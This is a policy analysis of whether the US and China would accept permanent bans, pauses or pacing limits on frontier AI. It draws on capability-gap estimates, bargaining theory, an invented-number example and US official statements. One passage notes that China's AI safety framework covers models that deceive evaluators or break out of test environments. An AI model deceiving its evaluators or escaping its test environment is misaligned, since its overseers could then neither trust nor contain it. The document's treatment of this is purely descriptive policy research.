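# American and Chinese Willingness to Accept Permanent or Temporary Limits on AI

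## The kinds of limit, the two suspicions and who speaks for each government

The United States and China are well ahead of every other country in building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers, campaigners and lately some heads of AI companies have asked governments to limit how capable these models become or how quickly they improve. An effective limit probably needs both governments, because if only one country had a limit, developers in the other could carry on. Each government will judge a limit partly as a rival, and may suspect that a permanent ban is meant to preserve the leader's advantage or that a short pause is meant to gain time.

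Much of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. But the Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, now writes about "SI companies" and "SI safety institutions" in the same sense. The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue of September 2026 is therefore about AI in general, and an American official who promises leadership in SI is not necessarily talking about superintelligence.

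### From guardrails to a permanent ban

Guardrails are rules on how AI is tested or used that don't cap how capable it may become. The two governments have agreed in outline on one guardrail, a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covered a speech in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. An AI agent that broke into websites in either country would likely trigger a warning.

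Pacing means slowing the rate of capability gains without stopping them. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed a version of it. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that under this proposal an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with continuing access to training, and checkpoints would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. The evaluator alone would be a guardrail, but the checkpoints could slow development.

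A temporary pause halts some AI development for a fixed or expected period. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, made the best-known proposal for one in an open letter in March 2023. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

In October 2025, the same institute issued a statement calling for a much stronger limit, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it. This prohibition is conditional, meaning it lasts until its conditions are met, however long that takes.

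A permanent ban on building superintelligence has no end date and no condition that would lift it. Stop AI, a small American protest group, campaigns for one. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar form, since its parties promise never in any circumstances to develop such weapons and it has no expiry date.

These kinds of limit can overlap in practice. A conditional prohibition amounts to a permanent ban if scientists never agree that superintelligence is safe, but only to a pause if they agree within two years. It therefore matters a great deal who decides whether the condition has been met, and a government that distrusts whoever decides may treat the prohibition as permanent. A renewable pause raises a similar problem, since the parties could keep renewing it indefinitely.

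### The lock-in objection and the stalling objection

The lock-in objection is that a lasting limit favours whoever leads now. A government that is behind would give up its chance to overtake, and the leader would keep its position without having to defend it.

The stalling objection is that a rival proposes a short limit in order to catch up or extend its lead. The suspicious government expects the rival to cheat, or to work on whatever the pause doesn't cover, and so to be stronger when development resumes.

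The two complaints do not divide neatly between Beijing and Washington, though Beijing has the more obvious grounds for fearing lock-in. Zhao pointed out that Amodei's essay pairs pacing with measures to preserve the American lead: blocking chip sales to China, preventing the theft of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and restricting unauthorised distillation (using one model's outputs to help train another). He said Beijing is likely to weigh the package's competitive effects as well as its safety benefits.

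But Washington could also complain of lock-in. The Next Web (2026) reported that China dominates AI patents and publications and that its investment in energy and manufacturing is far larger than America's. If a lasting cap on models shifted competition to these areas, it might lock in a ranking that favours China. Beijing could also complain of stalling, because a pause in training would not by itself pause chip production, where the American advantage is largest.

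### How far apart the two countries are

Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single capabilities index. On that index, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This comparison only approximates the gap between Chinese and American models. The strongest open models in Epoch's data come from Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Z.ai, but American firms also release open models, and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed.

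*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, found that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. The institute tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models four months older on the short tasks, and matched one almost seven months older on the longer attacks. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. It warns that these results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. The lag also may not keep narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that the best open model was 6 to 7 months behind on cyber.

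How far behind a Chinese model appears depends a good deal on the choice of test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, estimates models' ability from which models solve which test questions. In May 2026 it placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while the developer's own published results implied about two. Neither is disinterested, since DeepSeek has a product to promote and CAISI has a mandate to advance American leadership. CAISI has the better case because it fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to have trained on the answers. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model roughly level overall with an American model from six months earlier.

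*How far behind are open models*, by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, likewise argued that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The Next Web's article, by contrast, put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7%. A percentage difference in scores does not convert into months, and a small difference in score can hide a large difference in what a model can do. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model, with the strongest American models on 41 software flaws. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

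The gap in chips is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. (The H100, which first shipped in 2022, serves as a common unit.) Huawei's best chip has about half the H100's arithmetic performance, which puts it about four years behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, arrives at a similar 4% for 2026, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's output.

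China has more chips than it has produced, because it has also bought and smuggled foreign ones. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead, and puts China's share of the computing power added since 2022 at about 10% and the United States' share at 72%. It also estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total, though the range around that estimate is very wide.

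The gaps in models and chips give the two governments different reasons to worry about a pause. Six months is about as long as China's lag in models, so if American laboratories stopped and Chinese ones secretly did not, the Chinese might draw roughly level, which gives Washington a reason to suspect stalling. Beijing has reason to worry about chips. In the same six months, Nvidia could make about 11.5 million H100-equivalents at its 2026 rate, most of which would probably go to the United States, while Huawei made 440,000. A permanent limit would take effect while China is months behind in models and years behind in chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

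### Whose words count

Most of what American and Chinese officials say about AI does not commit their governments to anything. The firmest commitment the United States can make is an Article II treaty, which the president may ratify only after two thirds of the senators present consent. The president can also conclude an executive agreement, which is binding under international law but does not require that vote, or make a political commitment, which is a promise between governments that has no legal force. Statements about AI by individual senators do not bind the country, since the Senate can do so only by voting.

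The Commerce Department writes the export rules that decide which chips American firms may sell to China. It also houses CAISI, which Trump's AI Action Plan directs to evaluate Chinese frontier models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The Treasury leads the talks for the American side. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the round in New York on 20 September 2026. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that the agenda included AI, tariffs and critical minerals. The trade negotiations may therefore influence what either man says about AI.

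Bessent and Trump do not always sound alike, and where they differ, Trump's view prevails. On 10 November 2026, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is the primacy doctrine in brief.

In Beijing, authority runs down from Xi Jinping, whose speeches are not law but set the line that ministries follow. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but it is hardly an independent check, because the party leadership decides first. The foreign ministry gives the official position on diplomacy, and the commerce ministry gives it on trade and export controls. Newspapers such as the *People's Daily* and social media accounts such as the state broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian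 can try out a harder or softer line that the government may later disown. Scholars at affiliated think tanks can speak more freely still, and are often the first people foreigners meet.

| Rank | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Senate's consent to a treaty: allows a commitment that binds the country until it withdraws | Xi's speeches: set the line for party and state, without the force of law |
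| 2 | The president: a signed agreement or order binds, a remark shows only intention | The foreign and commerce ministries: state the official position; the commerce ministry also issues binding export rules |
| 3 | The Commerce Department: its export rules bind companies until it or the president changes them | State-linked newspapers and accounts: signal a mood and bind nobody |
| 4 | The Treasury secretary: describes the negotiating position and cannot commit the country alone | Affiliated think tanks: show which ideas officials tolerate or may be considering |

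The ranking is by force rather than usefulness. Bessent ranks last in his column, but readers can learn more about the talks from his speeches than from the Senate, which has no treaty before it.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 covers models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers validate safety during training. Zhao stressed that the framework is guidance. The binding rules are in the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply when a company offers AI to the public.

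Even a ministry's answer can be narrower than it looks. On 14 September, Reuters asked China's foreign ministry to respond to the appeals for slower development and to Amodei's argument that the United States would be less secure if China took the lead. The spokesman condemned threat narratives and vicious competition. Zhao read this as a reply to the framing, and it would be a mistake to count it as a refusal of pacing.

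### What can count as evidence of willingness

By November 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but not to cap anything, so the evidence on whether they would accept a cap is indirect. Analysts can use bargaining theory to work out when a short or a long limit should appeal to rivals whose relative strength is changing, but not whether leaders in either capital reason that way. Official texts show what a government wants others to think and what its own officials may safely repeat. Reactions to actual slowdown proposals are more direct evidence, but a rejection may be aimed at the proposer or at one clause rather than the limit itself. The record of talks shows the least a government will accept, since it will accept at least what it has signed and perhaps more than anyone has yet offered it.

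Earlier limits on nuclear weapons show how the same two states behaved when the stakes were real, though inspectors can count missiles far more easily than training runs. The record of kept and broken commitments helps show whether a promise would be believed, but a government may sincerely want a limit even when its rival has good reason to doubt its promise. Surveys and policy exercises are the only evidence here in which a researcher can change the length of a limit and hold the rest constant, but the people who answer do not govern. Draft agreements test whether any wording could satisfy both suspicions at once, but both governments would still have to want to sign.

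## What bargaining theory says about the length of a limit

Bargaining theory studies how states divide the gains from an agreement and why they sometimes fail to reach one. The political scientist Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that because fighting is costly, there is usually a settlement that both sides would prefer to war. Similarly, if a race to build superintelligence is dangerous for both the United States and China, some limit should leave both better off. The question is what stops them from agreeing on one, and whether the length of the limit could make agreement easier.

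### A longer limit is easier to keep but harder to agree

Two governments must agree on a deal before they can keep it, and they usually want different deals. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models this process in two stages. In the first, each state holds out for the deal it prefers, and both suffer from having no deal until one gives in. In the second, they carry out the deal, and either could gain by cheating until the other notices and abandons the deal for good.

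The second stage, enforcing the agreement, is easier when states care about the future and can detect cheating quickly. A state that expects decades of benefit from an agreement has a lot to lose by breaking it. This is the usual argument for long agreements.

But patience makes the first stage worse. If the terms will matter for decades, it is worth holding out for better ones, and a year's delay costs comparatively little. When the states don't settle at once, the expected delay in the model is

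(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x − y is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses by having no deal, and r is the rate at which both discount future benefits. In Fearon's own illustration, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one and the states discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest case, they agree within a year about 63% of the time. If they discount by only 5%, the expected delay doubles from one year to two, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to 39%.

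The same reasoning implies that states settle sooner when an agreement's benefits will end by an earlier date. Central banks that want to prop up a currency tend to agree quickly, while border disputes and civil wars can drag on for years because a settlement would last indefinitely. This evidence is rough, as Fearon admits, since nobody has a good measure of how much leaders care about the future. The result also depends partly on there being only two possible deals. If states can propose any compromise, the theory makes no clear prediction.

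On this account, Washington and Beijing should find it easier to agree on a six-month pause than on a permanent ban. However, this holds only if the pause has little effect after it ends. If six months could decide who builds superintelligence first, or if both sides expect to keep renewing the pause, its terms would matter for about as long as a ban's, and the bargaining should be about as hard.

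In the model, the state that loses less from having no deal can hold out longer and tends to get its way. When neither state knows how much the other loses without a deal, each holds out to show that its own losses are small. A government that privately fears an AI catastrophe therefore has a reason to hide its fear, so a government's public confidence is weak evidence that it isn't worried.

The absence of an agreed cap on AI could mean that the American and Chinese governments don't want one, or that they don't believe anyone could enforce one. States that think a deal is unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously over it. Fearon expects them to discuss how monitoring might work, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all.

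### When one side expects to lose power

The threat of retaliation deters cheating only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. Fearon notes that this threat can fail when a deal changes which side will be stronger later. This is a serious problem for limits on AI, because if a state secretly built superintelligence during a pause, its rival's threat to resume development might no longer matter.

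Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a change in power has to be before it prevents agreement. Suppose a weak state will soon be strong. To prevent an attack now, it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could win by fighting, and it may have to spread the concessions over several years. Once strong, it will want to stop making them. The rival can foresee this, so it may attack while it still has the advantage, even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is.

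The bargain fails if power shifts, within one period, by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In the simplest version, with patient states, this happens when the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the disputed value that war would destroy. For example, if war would destroy a fifth of the value, the bargain fails when that chance increases by more than 25 percentage points.

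If we replace war with an all-out AI race, the argument supports the stalling objection. During a pause, the leader expects to lose power relative to the follower. The follower may promise not to exploit its gains, but it will have little reason to keep that promise after catching up. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, observe that in the models of Fearon and Powell a rising state wants peace so that it can keep growing stronger. (They think this is incomplete, since Germany and Japan were weak and rising before the Second World War and fought anyway.) If a follower would welcome a pause whether it cared about safety or only wanted time to catch up, the leader learns little from its acceptance.

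Without a limit, the follower faces a similar problem because it may expect to lose power suddenly when the leader succeeds. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies the 1995 argument to superintelligence, claims that such commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A permanent ban could avoid both shifts in power if it really froze the two countries' ranking. By Powell's reasoning, this is the ban's main attraction, though it also raises the lock-in objection.

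Shifting power also weakens the case for long agreements. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* models two sides that repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The more likely they are to bargain again, the worse the commitment problem becomes, because the side losing strength has more future rounds to fear. So a permanent ban is easier to keep only if it holds the balance of power roughly steady.

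Gradual limits may work better. Powell examines bargaining over things that are sources of power, such as strategically important land. Small concessions need not lead to fighting if each one shifts the military balance only slightly, but a concession that shifts it sharply, such as handing over a mountain pass, can make the weaker side fight. If power grows with AI capability without sudden jumps, the two countries might pace AI development through a series of small bargains. Bargaining would probably stall just before any threshold beyond which one country dominates.

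### Why states choose a fixed term

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos models states that don't know, when they sign an agreement, how it will divide the gains. They can give it a fixed term, see who benefits, and then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are about the division, the more attractive a fixed term becomes.

Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties can't tell what the agreement did. Koremenos tested her model on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years.

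Neither government can know in advance whom a cap on AI would hurt more, which is one reason a fixed term seems suitable. But they might still not know when it ends. If China narrowed the gap during a two-year cap, American officials could blame the cap, smuggled chips or better Chinese engineering, and each explanation would suggest different terms for the next agreement.

A fixed term also helps less with changes that both sides can foresee. A state that expects to be stronger in two years will be happy to renegotiate then, but its rival will expect to bargain from a worse position. Koremenos's solution therefore works best when neither government is confident about who will gain, and the stalling objection arises when one of them is.

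### Inspection that reveals too much

All these agreements depend on each side being able to see what the other is doing. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to be confident of catching a violation, but if they also learn the other side's weaknesses, their government may do better by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the deal. No deal works when one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow.

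If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state would let its rival inspect as closely as necessary. The temptation to cheat matters because it determines how close the inspection needs to be.

Spies and newspapers could check the naval treaties of the 1920s without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide. Limits on aircraft were harder to check, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon switch to bombers. France wanted inspections before it would accept limits on air and land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how small its stocks of war material were. The powers limited their large warships but kept competing in other weapons.

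Iraq in the 1990s shows how easily others can misread a refusal. To be sure that Iraq had no banned weapons, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed inspectors because he feared for his regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but after the 2003 invasion it turned out that there were none.

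Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Cold War arms talks. They calculate that the three rivalries together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore appeared in some very expensive arms races, though it didn't necessarily cause all of this spending.

AI looks more like the aircraft than the battleships. *Dual Use Deception* classifies technologies partly by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, since this affects how much monitoring a deal needs. The same data centre might train a dangerous model one month and run an ordinary commercial service the next. An inspector able to tell the difference might also learn how a laboratory trains its models, which is what a rival would most like to know. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, applies the trade-off to AI. It adds that some nuclear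 agreements worked partly because both sides accepted parity, but a country that hopes for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may have no such reason for restraint.

A total ban generally requires closer monitoring than a generous cap, because one successful violation would change the balance more. But a broader ban can be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the interwar powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, so that nobody would have had to tell army trucks from civilian ones, though the economic cost might have been too high. A ban on every large training run would similarly remove the need to tell dangerous models from useful ones, but both countries would have to give up the useful models too.

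Short limits have a drawback too, because they leave less time to catch cheating. If it takes four months to discover a secret training run, a cheater could go undetected for most of a six-month pause. The same delay might matter less under a ban lasting decades, unless the cheater could reach superintelligence in that time.

Neutral inspectors could help by reporting only whether a state had complied, but both governments would have to trust them and believe that the other's spies hadn't infiltrated the inspection team. Better satellites and sensors could reduce the need for inspectors. However, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that technology that improves monitoring can also improve espionage, so it doesn't always make arms control easier.

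### A worked example with invented numbers

A small example can show how these considerations combine. All its numbers are invented, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Two states are racing to build superintelligence. Being first is worth 100 and being second costs 60. There is also some chance, q, that the race ends in a catastrophe, which costs each side 500 whoever was ahead. If a state has a chance p of being first when there is no catastrophe, racing is worth

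(1 − q) × [100p − 60(1 − p)] − 500q

The leader has a 0.7 chance of being first. Without a catastrophe, racing is worth 70 − 18 = 52 to it, so its expected value from racing is 52 − 552q, where q is the chance of catastrophe. A permanent ban would freeze the ranking. If that is worth +10 to the leader and −10 to the follower, the leader prefers the ban only when 52 − 552q is less than 10, which requires q to be above about 7.6%.

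The follower's answer depends on how likely it thinks it is to win. If it accepts that its chance is only 0.3, the race is worth −12 to it even with no risk of catastrophe. The ban is worth −10, so it prefers the ban at any risk. If it believes it has an even chance, the race is worth 20 − 520q, and it prefers the ban only when the risk is above about 5.8%. The lock-in objection therefore appeals most to a follower that expects to overtake the leader.

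The level of risk at which the follower would prefer a ban also depends on how much it minds staying second. If its loss from a frozen ranking were 40 instead of 10, the risk would have to be above about 5.7%, even if the follower accepted the 0.3 odds. A leader that put the loss from a catastrophe at 5,000 instead of 500 would prefer the ban at any risk above about 0.8%. People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can therefore still disagree about a ban because they differ on how bad the catastrophe would be.

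Suppose a temporary pause would give researchers time to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3%. Each side gains from the pause if its odds stay the same (0.7 for the leader and 0.3 for the follower), but loses if they fall by 0.1.

| Outcome | Value to the leader | Value to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, 5% risk | 24.4 | −36.4 |
| Pause, 3% risk, odds unchanged | 35.4 | −26.6 |
| Pause, 3% risk, own odds fall by 0.1 | 19.9 | −42.2 |
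| Permanent ban | 10 | −10 |

The two losses in the third row can't both happen, because one side's odds fall only if the other's rise. Both states gain if the leader's chance after the pause is between about 0.63 and 0.76. But the leader might expect secret Chinese training runs to reduce its odds to 0.6, while the follower expects American chip production to reduce its own to 0.2. Each would then fear a loss and turn down a pause that might have helped both.

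The follower in this table prefers the permanent ban to even the best pause, while the leader prefers even the worst pause to the ban. The lock-in and stalling objections would suggest roughly the reverse. If the risk without a limit were 10%, however, both would prefer the ban to racing, whether the follower put its odds at 0.3 or 0.5. Each government's beliefs about the danger and about its chances of catching up or being caught matter more than whether the limit is permanent or temporary.

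The leader's perception of the risk probably matters most, because the leader has the most to give up. In this example, the leader would reject a ban if it estimated the risk at 7% and accept one at 8%. Real governments are unlikely to have estimates nearly that precise, and the two governments may disagree. If the leader estimated the risk at 2%, it would reject a ban even if the follower were certain of disaster.

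### What the example leaves out

The example treats each country as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a state with two factions, where the one in power decides whether to fight. If winning a war would help that faction stay in office, it may prefer to fight even when a settlement would be better for the country as a whole. A president or party leadership that expected to benefit politically from winning the AI race might reject a limit for the same reason. Leaders might instead accept a limit if voters or senior officials came to fear AI enough to punish them for continuing to race. An American president could also abandon a predecessor's agreement, so a ban intended to be permanent might not last.

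Third countries make a ban less valuable. Suppose that after the two leading states stop, other countries' projects still leave a 2% chance of catastrophe. The ban is then worth about −0.2 to the leader instead of +10, and the leader prefers it only if it puts the risk from racing above about 9.5%, up from 7.6%. Bringing in more countries could speed up the talks, since Fearon suggests that a state holding out for better terms may worry that the others will make a deal without it. But that worry would put little pressure on Washington or Beijing, since neither can be left out.

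The risk of cheating has a similar effect. If the leader sees a one in ten chance that its rival will secretly break the ban and win, the ban is worth 3 to the leader and the threshold rises to about 8.9%. The true figure would be higher, because a secret project could cause the catastrophe. The follower has to make the same calculation about the leader, which starts closer to superintelligence and so might need less time to cheat successfully.

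The example also assumes that everyone would recognise superintelligence, but the two governments might define it differently. The American habit of calling all AI "super intelligence" may make a common definition harder to agree on. Laboratories would approach any threshold gradually, so one government could believe it was complying while the other saw a violation. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model, but they note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state might be punished even if it complied.

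## American official texts on AI dominance and limits

In the worked example, the leader had the most to give up, and whether it would accept a limit depended largely on its own estimate of the danger. The United States leads in both models and chips, and since January 2025 its official policy has been to keep global dominance in AI. Officials have set out this policy in an executive order, an action plan, a security strategy and many speeches. They mostly argued against rules that would bind only American companies or that an international body would write. None of the main texts discusses a cap that would also bind China.

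### The doctrine's first year

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after taking office. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens by attributing American leadership to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit. Its policy statement, extracted by the Benton Institute under the same title, commits the United States to "sustain and enhance" its global dominance in AI for the sake of national security, a competitive economy and human flourishing.

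The order calls for the United States to both sustain and enhance its AI dominance. A permanent ban that froze the present ranking would sustain that dominance but could not enhance it. The order also doesn't define dominance, so officials have no agreed way to tell when the lead is large enough.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet on the order, accuses the Biden administration of "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI". Trump had revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Biden's order had required companies to report on their most powerful models and share safety test results, but it set no caps. The Trump administration thus treated even fairly light guardrails as a threat to American leadership from the start.

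Vice President JD Vance presented the doctrine at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. He said the United States was the leader in AI and the administration "plans to keep it that way", in a passage reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not sign the summit's joint statement, which more than 60 nations signed. The statement was non-binding and put no cap on AI.

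Vance also warned against working with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI (Stancy 2025, *'Deregulatory flavor'*). He was speaking largely to governments tempted by cheap technology from authoritarian states, so his warning is weaker evidence about talks on limits than it sounds.

The January order had given officials 180 days to write a plan, and they published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan describes a race for global dominance and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". In a quotation at the front, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan compares the AI race to the space race, which had a finish line, but doesn't identify one for AI.

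The plan does address some dangers. It gives CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks and recommends research into how models work and how to control them. To help enforce export controls, it also suggests location checks on advanced chips, so that officials can tell if the chips have reached a country of concern. The same checks could help inspectors find undeclared data centres under a mutual limit, if China agreed to put them in its own chips.

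Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, stated the doctrine's position on international rules most clearly in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He also listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. Dismissing the risk goes further than objecting to one type of regulator, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to accept limits from anyone.

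Even so, the administration hasn't refused every international text on AI. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025), a Reuters report, describes the United States as having rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. But it mentions that members of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, had just approved a pact on AI. The United States is a member, and APEC works by consensus.

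The National Security Strategy of December 2025 repeats this ambition more mildly. The administration wants American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". But the strategy also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promises to prevent domination by others. Preventing a Chinese victory is a more modest aim than securing an American one, and a mutual ban on superintelligence could help achieve it.

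### Chip controls and the two meanings of dominance

Officials use "dominance" for two different goals: having the rest of the world run on American chips and models, and keeping China from having the best ones. Export controls serve the second goal but partly undermine the first, because Huawei can make the chip sales in China that Nvidia can't.

The administration has moved back and forth between them. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD resume selling less advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025) reported that Beijing was urging Chinese companies to avoid the Nvidia chips. Bessent took this to mean that the Chinese were worried Nvidia would become the standard there, which he evidently saw as a reason to sell. That December, Trump said he would allow sales of a much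 stronger chip, the H200, for a 25% share.

During 2026 the emphasis moved back towards denial. In his June speech in New York, *American Economic Statecraft in the 21st Century*, Bessent said that economic security begins at home. Fox Business' *Bessent lays out 5 principles guiding Trump admin's approach to economic statecraft* summarised his view that industries such as semiconductors and AI are sources of national power and that the United States must lead in each. In July, Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported that the administration planned to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security. It mentioned these measures alongside Trump's efforts to keep advanced chips from China and Xi's threat to withhold critical minerals.

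The United States took two further steps in November, just before Trump's visit to Shenzhen. On the 15th, it and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. New chip restrictions followed on the 16th, less than a week after Bessent told an audience in New York that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple".

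Chip controls are a limit on AI, though only on China's. American officials accept that governments may restrict the computing power behind frontier models, even at the cost of lost sales, but they haven't accepted the same restriction on American companies. The controls also make a mutual cap harder to negotiate. If they stayed in force during a pause, the United States would keep accumulating chips faster than China. Lifting them as part of the deal would give up the measure officials rely on most to keep the lead.

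### Guardrails in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026).

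The Accord is a soft guardrail, because a company could leave it without breaking any law. It would therefore be of limited use even if Washington agreed to a cap with Beijing. Before promising China a halt, the American government would need some power to make American laboratories stop. External auditors might still be useful, since those who already knew the laboratories could check a halt sooner than newcomers could.

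Trump went a little further after the midterm elections. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records an interview that aired on 8 November, five days after his party lost both the House and the Senate. Asked whether the country should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, he replied that they were manageable. He said "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working on them with Democrats, but he did not want regulation that put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) contrasts this with his earlier preference for letting companies police themselves, and says it is unclear how far he would go.

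Two days later Bessent described the new dialogue with China to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. Bessent said the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction and was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. The guardrails he expected the two sides to discuss were testing, the alert channel and ways to keep human judgment in command of the technology.

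Still, Bessent's language was very different from Vance's. The Straits Times quoted him as saying that two nations could "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". He also said that both presidents wanted a relationship based on balance and reciprocity, and gave the example of trade, where each side is to consider better tariff treatment for $30 billion of the other's goods. He did not propose reciprocity in AI, which would be awkward for a government committed to dominance, and he warned that there should be "no illusions" about the two countries' differences.

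Trump stated the doctrine bluntly at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. He said the United States was against "globalist regulation" and against "anything to control or stifle SI", and that his government would not permit either. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need careful management.

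He was using SI in the administration's broad sense, since he told the summit that Americans had just invented it and that it was already producing prosperity. The White House website also uses the term broadly. Its list of top priorities, which appears with *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), a release about an interview he gave from Shenzhen, begins with "Lead the World in SI". Trump has therefore rejected control of AI as a whole, but these remarks do not show what he would think of a ban limited to superintelligence.

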